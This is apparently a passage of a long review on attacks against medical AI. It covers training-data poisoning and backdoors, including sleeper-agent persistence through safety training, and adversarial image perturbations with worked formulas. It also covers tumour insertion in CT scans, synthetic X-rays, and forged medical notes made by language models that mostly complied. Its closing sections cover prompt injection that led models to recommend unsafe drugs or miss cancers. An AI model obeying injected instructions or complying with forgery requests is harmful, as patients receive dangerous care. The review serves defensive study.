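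The attack worked on nearly every group. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each group a vulnerability score, which measures how fast, as the share of false labels grows, the group's rate of missed pneumonia rises relative to the rate for all patients. A score above zero means that the group's rate rose more than the overall rate. Women scored 3.91 and men 3.59. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable at 3.85 and those aged 40 to 60 the least at 0.94. One subgroup, girls and women under 20, scored slightly below zero. Some damage spread to similar patients. For example, an attack on people aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60.

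The bias carried over to patients at other hospitals. In two outside collections of 191,023 and 230,711 X-rays, the scores for women were 3.18 and 3.12, respectively. The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over, but the outside collections included no children in whom the effect could have appeared.

The title calls these attacks undetectable, which is too strong. The vulnerability score compares a group with the whole, so it can be high even if the overall figures also change. If women make up half of the pneumonia cases and the model's miss rate for them rises by 40 percentage points, the overall miss rate rises by 20 points, which is easy to notice. If the target group makes up only 5% of the cases, the overall rate rises by 2 points. In either case, a test with correct labels and separate results for each group would reveal the gap. The attack is easiest to hide when the group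 is small or the dataset doesn't record who belongs to it. Leaving out sex and age doesn't protect the group either, because models can infer both from the image, as Kulkarni and colleagues note.

The effect of this kind of poisoning depends on the share of cases relabelled rather than the number. Suppose a fraction p of women with a certain X-ray pattern have pneumonia, and the attacker relabels a share r of those cases as negative. The fraction labelled as pneumonia is then (1 − r)p, and a model that fits the data well will learn that figure. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the model's score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, below a threshold of 0.5. The correct labels in the same group counteract the false ones, so reaching this score takes 500 false labels in a group with 1,000 pneumonia cases and 5,000 in a group with 10,000.

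Random errors do much less damage. If each label flips with probability q in either direction, the fraction becomes 0.5 + (1 − 2q)(p − 0.5), which stays on the same side of 0.5 as p for any q below 0.5. *SoK* (2024), a study of security and privacy risks in health care AI, tested random flips on disease prediction models built from MIMIC-III. Flipping 10% of the labels barely changed the accuracy of five of the six models.

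Those accuracies are less reassuring than they look, because a model that ignores patients' data can also keep its accuracy under most poisoning. One of the models, a support vector machine, scored 88.5% with a tenth of the labels flipped and 11.5% with half of them flipped. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model had given every patient the common answer in the first case and the rare one in the second.

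### False medical facts in web text

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can reach it without breaking into anything. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this risk in medicine in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research took place, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, by adding false medical statements written by an AI model. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

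*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when false statements made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. According to NYU Langone, the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models also failed to identify the poisoned models. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

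This attack needs no trigger, since anybody who asks about the falsified topic may get the false answer. The benchmarks probably missed it because they cover medicine thinly. They consist mostly of exam questions with fixed answers, and may include none on the one operation or vaccine about which a model has learned falsehoods. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, expect newer tests that ask for a full diagnosis or treatment plan to expose a poisoned model more readily. They may be right about false facts, because more of them can appear in a long answer. Such tests would not help expose a backdoor unless they happened to contain its trigger.

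Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares the medical claims in a model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues report its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, as 81.3%, but the recall of 91.9% and F1 score of 85.7% they also report imply a precision of about 80%.

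The check's precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, a precision of 80% means that the check also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a hospital where one answer in a hundred was harmful, only about one warning in 25 would be correct. The even split is an assumption, but any test in which harmful passages are more common than in practice will overstate the check's precision. A knowledge graph also cannot check a model that outputs a number, such as a mortality score, because a number contains no claim to look up.

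### The number or the share of poisoned examples

The number of documents an attacker must plant to poison 0.001% of the training data depends on the size of the training set. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 0.001% is about 70 documents in a training set of 12 billion tokens and about 1,550 in one of 260 billion. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because attackers would have to plant more text.

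Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, from scratch. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. They chose a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger because they could measure this during training by how much less predictable the text became with the trigger present.

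The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also began working at a similar stage of training in each model.

The weighted sum above suggests why. In one pass through the data, each poisoned example moves v by an amount that depends on the step size and the error for that example. Adding clean data adds steps between the poisoned examples, but those steps don't change v. In a real network, clean examples do change the weights that respond to the trigger, so the number of poisoned examples needed is only approximately independent of the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues call it "near-constant".

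They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training a published model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the proportion of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples they needed. They repeated that test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and got the same result.

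### Do 100 to 500 examples suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are often enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues provide the best support for the claim that dataset size doesn't matter, but they tested only language models, none of them medical, and the largest they trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. The behaviours they tested were also simple, and they leave open whether a more complex one would take more examples. A backdoor that gave slightly wrong doses to one kind of patient might well need more.

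The lower end of the range depends on the stage of training. A hundred documents were too few when Souly et al. trained models from scratch. Souly et al. and Goh et al. both cite work by Wan et al. in which 100 examples were enough during instruction tuning, a later and much smaller stage in which a language model learns to follow requests.

For image models, the evidence is older and more mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared attacks that alter a few training pictures to make a model misclassify one chosen image. When the number of altered pictures and the size of the dataset both varied, one method's success rate rose from 46% of trials with 5 altered pictures to 72% with 100, while another's fell from 100% to 82%, so no single number describes both methods. These attacks also differ from backdoors, which are meant to work on any image containing a trigger.

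None of the clinical experiments described here shows whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Testing this would require keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did. Lyu and colleagues used one dataset of one size and also changed the training loss. Kulkarni and colleagues varied the share, which should be what matters for attacks without a trigger. Alber and colleagues' result is also usually quoted as a share.

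The distinction matters less for many clinical models because their datasets are small. Two hundred and fifty poisoned examples would be 1.8% of the 14,068 visits Lyu and colleagues trained on, and 1.4% of the roughly 18,500 X-rays Kulkarni and colleagues used. Under either theory, an attacker would need to add about the same number of examples to such a dataset, and a technician who handles a few thousand scans a year could supply them. The dispute makes a large practical difference only for models trained on millions of records or on the web. If the required number is fixed, one person with a few hundred web pages could affect a model that thousands of hospitals use, provided the backdoor lasts until deployment.

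### A pretrained model that many hospitals reuse

Few hospitals or medical software companies train a language model from scratch, because it costs too much. Most fine-tune a pretrained model that someone else has published. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes this as common practice among clinical researchers, who adapt models such as BioBERT or GatorTron to extract information from records or summarise notes. Goh and colleagues point out that privacy rules add to the demand for open models, since a hospital that must keep its data in house often needs a model that runs on its own computers.

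These models also build on one another. In the experiment on mortality scores, BioBERT started from the weights of BERT, and ClinicalBERT started from the weights of BioBERT. A backdoor in BERT would have had to survive two rounds of further training to reach ClinicalBERT, and a third when a hospital adapted that model to its own notes.

An attacker can poison the web text used to train a model or alter a finished model, and the two methods require different access. To poison web text, an attacker only has to publish pages that a developer will later collect, but cannot know which pages the developer will keep. To alter a finished model, an attacker needs a copy of its weights, which anyone can download if the model is public, and some way to get people to use the altered copy, but doesn't need the original training data. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language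 Models*, describes methods that plant backdoors in models for images and text without that data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that uses no training data at all. The researchers inserted chosen medical falsehoods by directly changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. They checked the insertions on 1,025 false statements.

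The attacker does not need access to a hospital in either case. The hospital cannot tell what has happened to the model's weights by inspecting them, a problem that Hatherley and colleagues describe as training opacity.

### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

In the weighted-sum model, clean fine-tuning would never remove a backdoor, because clean examples do not change v. Real networks share weights between tasks, so further training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the earlier training, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases.

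Results conflict on whether backdoors survive full safety training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In a supplementary experiment by Souly and colleagues, backdoors from the first stage of training did not survive it. They report that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that produce gibberish persisted, while most of those that unlock harmful answers did not. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2024, found that backdoors could persist through all the standard safety training methods, especially in larger models.

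Goh and colleagues rely on the Anthropic result to warn that a hospital cannot count on safety training to clean a compromised model. The warning is fair, but Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning a model that had already finished its first stage of training. Their result therefore applies best to a supplier or hacker who tampers with a finished model. The evidence is weaker for poisoned web pages. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from the planted document to a model that still misbehaves after realistic safety training.

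None of these tests involved a hospital adapting a model to a clinical task. When a hospital adapts a general language model to predict mortality, the model outputs a score instead of text. A backdoor that once produced gibberish may then do nothing, or may push the score in an unintended direction. An attacker who wants a particular clinical effect would have to guess what the hospital will use the model for. Lyu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inserting their backdoor during the last round of training. A vendor that sells a finished product, or someone who has broken into the vendor's systems, could do the same.

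### Federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker can poison the shared model through one of the participating hospitals. In each round, every site trains the model on its own patients' data and sends the change in weights to a central server, which averages the changes. With K sites of equal size, the new weights are θ + (1/K) × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K), where θ is the weights at the start of the round and Δₖ is the change from site k.

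The attacker needs control of one site, either as a dishonest staff member or as an intruder on its computers. The simplest attack is to poison that site's own records and let training run as usual. An attacker who controls the site's software can also tamper with the weight changes it sends back, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning. Neither attack requires seeing another hospital's data.

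Averaging gives only limited protection against a backdoor. Suppose one hospital in ten is poisoned. The server divides its contribution by ten, but in the weighted-sum model the nine honest hospitals contribute nothing to v, because none of their patients has the trigger. The backdoor therefore grows at about a tenth of the speed, but it still forms if training lasts long enough. An attack that uses false labels without a trigger is less effective, because the nine honest hospitals have patients from the same group and their correct labels counteract the false ones.

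A central developer who suspects poisoning can inspect the training images, but the server in a federated project holds only the weight changes. Some projects also encrypt those changes so that the server can read only their sum. This protects patients' privacy but hides which hospital sent an unusual change.

The figures from the other experiments do not transfer directly to this setting, because Souly, Lyu and Kulkarni and their respective colleagues all trained their models in one place. The number of poisoned records one hospital would need probably depends on how many sites take part, how long each trains between rounds and whether the server limits the size of a single site's contribution. After the joint training, a hospital may also fine-tune the shared model on its own patients' data. Nobody in these studies tested whether that would remove a backdoor another hospital had planted.

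## Altered scans and falsified records

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data or weights may still be able to alter the scans or records it is given. The fault is then in one patient's scan or record, so retraining the model doesn't remove it, and tests on the hospital's archive don't reveal it.

A radiologist who looks at a faintly altered scan still sees the true disease and can overrule the model. Changes to the visible content, such as an added tumour, can mislead both the radiologist and the model.

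### How a faint change moves a score

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can run nearly the same calculation on the pixels to increase it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, x′ is the altered image and L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would grow if that pixel became brighter. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so it makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss.

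Suppose the model is a weighted sum, z = w·x + b, and gives a tumour probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an image that shows a tumour, the loss is −ln p and its gradient is −(1 − p)w. The attacker should therefore darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel lowers z by ε times the size of its weight, and the small contributions all add up:

fall in z = ε × number of pixels × mean absolute weight

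An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, z falls by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. A probability of 0.88 corresponds to a z of 1.99, so the attack brings z down to about 0.02 and the probability to about 0.51. Two grey levels would bring it to 0.13. (The calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, which can change in only one direction.)

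Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel moves one grey level up or down at random, the typical change in z is √50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.009. The calculated pattern changes z 224 times as much. A model's stability on grainy scans is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attack.

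A reviewer would not find the weakness by reading this model, even with its weights printed as a picture, because no single weight is suspicious. The weakness comes from adding up a very large number of inputs, and an attacker needs the list of weights to exploit it.

A risk score with 20 inputs is harder to shift unnoticed than the output of a model that reads scans. If each input has a weight of 0.3 per standard deviation, shifting the score by 1.97 requires changing all 20 inputs by about a third of a standard deviation, or a few by much more. For a heart rate with a standard deviation of 18 beats a minute, that third is six beats a minute. The altered value would not look odd, but a nurse can check it against the monitor, and the laboratory can check a blood result against its log. Nobody can tell by eye that a pixel is one grey level too dark.

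A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and keeping the total change to each pixel within ε. This method, projected gradient descent, requires white-box access. An attacker without that access can calculate the pattern on a similar model, and it may also work on the target.

### Tests on medical models

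In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to doctors' attention in *Science*. In one example, faint, calculated noise made a classifier label a harmless mole as malignant. They argued that medicine was an attractive target because payments and approvals depend on diagnoses, which might give people who are not hackers in the usual sense a reason to alter an image.

In 2021, Ma and colleagues found that medical image classifiers were easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. They attributed this partly to the fine biological texture of medical images and partly to networks that were larger than the task required. But altered medical images were also easier to detect than altered photographs, and simple detectors separated them from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Such detectors generally do much worse against attackers who know about them and adapt to them.

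Since then, developers of image readers have also come to rely on shared pretrained models, often called foundation models. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single noise pattern could disrupt several of them. They used seven public models that turn small squares of a tissue image into lists of features, and trained a simple classifier on each model's features to recognise nine tissue types. They then calculated one pattern using one model, UNI2-h, and added it unchanged to new images.

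UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine types. The pattern also worked on models that were not used to design it. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise of the same maximum strength had a negligible effect, as expected from the weighted sum. The calculation took about 13 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

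Wang, Yang and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about the patient. Before the attack, the classifier was right 97.37% of the time.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on the images used to design the pattern | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| The exact image | 0% | 95.00% |
| The type of tissue | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| Nothing about the patient | 14.10% | 12.27% |

An attacker who has a copy of one patient's image can add a pattern that makes the model fail on that image every time but barely affects its results on other patients' images. This attack would be very hard to detect from a hospital's accuracy figures. A laboratory would probably notice a general pattern within a day, because it would cause errors on nearly every slide.

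These numbers may not apply directly to a hospital. The pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 grey levels, far more than in the worked example. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but found that stronger patterns were visible. On images from a different collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. They tested small squares rather than whole-slide diagnoses and did not attack a commercial product, although they warn that proprietary and regulated products could be vulnerable. That warning applies most directly to vendors that build on one of the seven public models.

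Pathology models also make mistakes without an attacker. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) describes them as fragile under realistic image changes, which include staining, blur and compression.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) slightly redrew whole X-rays instead of adding noise to them. An image generator reconstructed each X-ray, and software adjusted the generator's text input until the disease classifier failed. This required white-box access, because the attack used the classifier's gradients. When the classifiers had to recognise atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, their AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, which is about chance or worse. On a task with 15 findings, it fell to between 0.44 and 0.49.

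Clinicians gave the same reading as before for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images, which is good evidence that the disease was still visible. For the 15 findings, they gave the same reading 73.8% of the time. Some of the changed readings may be ordinary variation, since clinicians also read the same unaltered X-ray differently on different occasions. In other cases the redrawing may have changed something visible, making it less clear that the model was wrong to change its output.

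Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with standard medical fine-tuning dropped to about 25–26% on images altered using projected gradient descent. Training on altered images helped a great deal, but that defence has its own drawbacks. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, misled several such models across six types of medical imaging with only black-box access. The wrong answers were clinically plausible, so a doctor who read only the answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

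### Adding or removing a tumour

An attacker who changes the visible content of a scan doesn't need to know anything about the hospital's model, because the altered scan shows a different disease to anyone who reads it. The best-known demonstration is CT-GAN, which Mirsky and colleagues built in 2019. It added lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans or removed them, using a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones.

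Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those with a tumour removed. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about it, the attack still succeeded with 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones. The warning helped much less with removals, perhaps because radiologists look again at a suspicious lump but not at tissue that seems healthy. Three readers are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the effect is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

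The team also tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they secretly connected a small device to its network near a CT scanner. The device intercepted and altered scans on their way to the archive, which was possible because the scans were sent unencrypted. An attacker would have needed a few moments alone with the equipment, which a cleaner, a contractor or a confident visitor might get.

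Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on mammograms in 2021, with a diagnostic model and five breast radiologists. Altering the images made the model misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. The radiologists, who were looking for altered images, identified between 29% and 71% of them, so even the best reader missed more than a quarter.

### Whether radiologists recognise a synthetic X-ray

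CT-GAN changed part of a real scan. Newer software can produce an entire X-ray from a written description, so an intruder could file an examination that never took place. Mickael Tordjman, who warned about fabricated fractures in lawsuits, led a study that tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, the team first asked the radiologists to judge image quality and make diagnoses, without mentioning synthetic images. Seven noticed that some of the X-rays were artificial.

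Once radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75% for images made with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% for chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised generator. Guessing would have given 50%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that individual accuracy on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%, and that years of experience made no difference. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both kinds of image, which would help a fraudster who needs a synthetic fracture to be diagnosed like a real one.

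In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made synthetic chest X-rays with newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists each viewed 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and 92.4% of the real ones.

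The detection rate depended on how the image was made. When the generator worked from text alone, readers caught 56.1% of its images. When it also received a real, normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age and added the disease to it, they caught 34.0%. The second method is closer to what an intruder could do with access to an archive full of suitable X-rays. Readers also agreed with each other less about these images, so a second opinion would not have helped much. Comparing a synthetic image side by side with a real one improved detection, which suggests that a patient's earlier X-rays might help a reader who suspects tampering.

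Checking X-rays by eye would also produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all X-rays in a hospital are real. Suppose one in 1,000 were synthetic and made from a real scan. Among 100,000 X-rays, readers with these rates would flag 34 of the 100 synthetic ones and about 7,570 real ones. Only about one in 220 of the flagged X-rays would be synthetic, and no department could investigate them all.

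Radiologists had trouble recognising synthetic images before the current generators existed. In a 2021 reader study, *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, they were 71% accurate on synthetic chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, about the same as for RoentGen five years later. The main change is that more people can now make such images. The 2021 images came from a network built for medical images, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues used general-purpose services that anyone can pay for.

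These studies measure whether radiologists can recognise an artificial image when asked to look for one. They don't document any change in a patient's care or measure how often such an image would deceive a clinic, a limitation that *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes in the Tordjman study. In ordinary work, deception should be harder because the radiologist also has the patient's history and earlier scans, but easier because nobody has told the radiologist to expect fakes.

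### AI-altered medical notes

Written records are easier to falsify than scans, and commercial language models can now do much of the falsifying. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) took ten templates for doctors' excuse notes from the web and asked three models to replace the patient's name, the doctor's name, the date or the diagnosis. They sent each model 2,100 plain-language requests, without using any special technique to bypass its safeguards.

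| Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.0% |
| GPT-image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 66.0% |

The models complied with 4,844 of the 6,300 requests, or 77%. Claude's refusal rate ranged from 100% for one document format to 7% for another, although the requests had the same purpose. Hospitals should therefore not rely on a model's safeguards to keep forged notes out of circulation.

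When the models complied, they didn't always produce a usable forgery. GPT-image-1.5 made the requested change correctly in 94.7% of the notes supplied as images, but it also changed something else in about a third of them. Gemini got the change right in only 36.6%. With the other two formats, all three models altered other parts of the note in most of their outputs.

Yadav and Yadav tested believability using only flawless forgeries. They asked 116 members of the public to imagine that they were teaching assistants who had to accept or flag students' notes. The participants accepted 64.1% of the altered notes, but the published counts imply that they accepted only about 56% of the unaltered ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They may have accepted the altered notes slightly more often because some unaltered templates still had placeholder names such as John Doe.

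An excuse note is very different from a clinical record, and a medical records clerk would probably be more careful than these volunteers. The result is most relevant to documents that come from outside the hospital, such as a referral letter or laboratory report that the patient brings. Staff may scan the document into the health record, where a language model later summarises it as fact. The forger needs no access to the hospital's systems. Changing an existing entry, by contrast, requires a staff member's login or control of a system that feeds data into the record, and normally leaves a trace in the log.

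### What signed images and protected transfer prevent

If neither radiologists nor models can reliably recognise an altered scan, the hospital can check whether the file has changed since the scanner produced it. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports recommendations to use invisible watermarks that embed identity data in the image, and cryptographic signatures that the equipment attaches at capture and links to the technologist.

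To sign an image, the scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key. Any computer with the matching public key can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The check detects a faint calculated pattern as reliably as an added tumour, because it doesn't depend on what the alteration looks like or how well the attacker understands the model.

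Protected transfer means the machines on the network prove their identity to each other and encrypt what they send. It would have stopped the device in the CT-GAN test from reading or changing the scans. It doesn't protect a file already in the archive, whereas a signature stays with the file.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Effect of a signature made at capture | Effect of protected transfer |
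|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to a scan | A position on the network between scanner and model, or permission to change files in the archive; also the weights of the model or a similar one | Reveals the change | Prevents it on the network but not in the archive |
| Tumour added to or removed from a scan | The same position or permission, but no knowledge of the model | Reveals the change | Prevents it on the network but not in the archive |
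| Synthetic X-ray filed as a new examination | Permission to add files to the archive, or none if the hospital accepts images from outside | Reveals it if the hospital rejects unsigned images | Keeps unknown machines from sending files, but not a dishonest employee |
| False value in the health record | A staff login or control of a connected system | None, since it covers only images | Protects values in transit, but not those that someone types in |
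| Altered note from outside | None | None, unless the issuing clinic signs its notes as well | None |

Signatures help only if software checks them and staff act on failures. The check has to happen before any processing, because the server changes every pixel when it rescales an image for the model. A signature can also break for harmless reasons, such as when an archive compresses an image or a technician corrects a misspelt name in the header. A trusted system then has to sign the new version. If harmless failures are common, staff will learn to ignore failed checks. An intruder who controls the scanner or steals its key can sign a false image that passes the check.

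Images that never had a signature are the hardest to verify. They include scans from older equipment, scans on discs that patients bring from other clinics, and phone photographs of moles. A hospital that rejected them all would harm more patients than it protected. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends verifying the source of outside images and comparing them with the patient's history before anyone makes a decision based on them. This may mean calling the clinic that took the scan or repeating an X-ray before an operation.

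## Hidden instructions to medical language models and agents

An outsider can plant instructions for a language model in a referral letter, even one whose medical facts are all true, without access to the hospital's computers, the model's weights or its training data. Unlike a faint change to a scan, the attack takes no calculation, because the instructions can be written in ordinary language.

### Why a model may follow instructions in a letter

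Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise incoming letters. The supplier has written standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to list the patient's diagnoses, drugs and allergies and to add nothing. When a doctor asks for a summary, software joins the system prompt s, the doctor's request u and the text of the letter d into one long sequence. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token yₜ from the probabilities

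p(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar can affect the choice, and the letter has to affect it for the summary to be useful.

The software puts markers between the three parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in the letter, but the priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's calculation prevents it from treating text in the letter as an instruction.

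SQL injection, the equivalent flaw in databases, has a reliable fix. The program sends the command first, and the database parses it before receiving values such as the patient's name, which it then treats only as data. A language model has no such separate step, because anything in its input, including patient data, can affect what it does.

The doctor may not be able to see the planted text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the possible hiding places. Suppose the letter lists warfarin, a blood thinner, and hidden text makes the model leave it out. The doctor, who asked for a summary to avoid reading four pages, sees a list of drugs without warfarin and signs it. The summary goes into the health record, where the next model treats it as the hospital's own text,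 and deleting the letter would not correct the record.

Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages, for example in a library of guidelines, and adds them to the model's input. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that clinically phrased injections in such passages can influence treatment decisions. A passage planted in a shared library could affect every patient for whom the software retrieves it, not just one patient as a planted letter would.

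### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often injected text led models to give dangerous advice. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and tested three small commercial models. Each model ran each scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

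Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint and then, at the third turn, asked for treatment. The researchers' software added the prompt injection to that request. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. At the fifth turn the patient asked whether the treatment was safe, and the sixth showed whether the model kept the same recommendation.

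| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models gave the unsafe advice at turn 4 in 4 of 108 conversations. The effect is large, although three runs of 12 scenarios provide less evidence than 36 different scenarios would. At turn 6 in the opioid scenarios, models gave inappropriate advice in 18 of 36 attacked conversations but also in 10 of 36 without an injection, so the injection explains only part of the total.

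The paper's abstract reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations in "extremely high-harm" scenarios. However, the paper lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 attacked conversations, so this figure appears to be swapped with the 42 of 45 reported for the class below. The difference is small (91.7% against 93.3%).

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models in a single scenario, in which a pregnant patient is offered thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None did so in five runs without the attack. The attack can therefore work, but five runs per model are too few to estimate how often. A model that recommended the drug only 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs in about one test out of 20. Newer models have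 since replaced all three, and their makers may have changed how they respond.

The route of the attack matters more for a hospital. In the flagship test, Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. Such code could often rewrite the answer on the screen as well, without involving the model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models follow injected instructions than that attackers are likely to deliver them this way. It also doesn't show how often models follow a command inside a letter that a doctor has asked them to summarise. Developers can train a model to treat documents as untrusted, which they can hardly do for its user's own messages.

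### Instructions hidden in cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues tested an attack route that is more plausible in hospitals, because patients bring in scans from outside. They took 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy, and asked four general-purpose models to describe them. They also told the models to report nothing abnormal, placing this instruction in the request, the image itself or the image before it.

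| Model | Cancers missed without an attack (54 answers each) | Cancers missed with an attack | Attacked answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

The counts in the last column add up to 509, but the paper reports 594 attacks in total. Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of cancers chosen because they were easy to see, so no hospital should have used them to read scans. All four models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

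Instructions in text too faint or small for a person to notice worked about as well as easily visible ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text in the image was easily visible but only 14% when it was faint, perhaps because the model could not read the faint text. If so, later models that read faint text better could be easier to attack this way.

### False facts in a clinician's voice

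A letter can also mislead a model without containing a command. If the letter falsely states that a cardiologist stopped the patient's warfarin, an accurate summary will repeat the false statement. A filter for commands will not catch this, and a model trained to ignore commands in documents will still repeat it.

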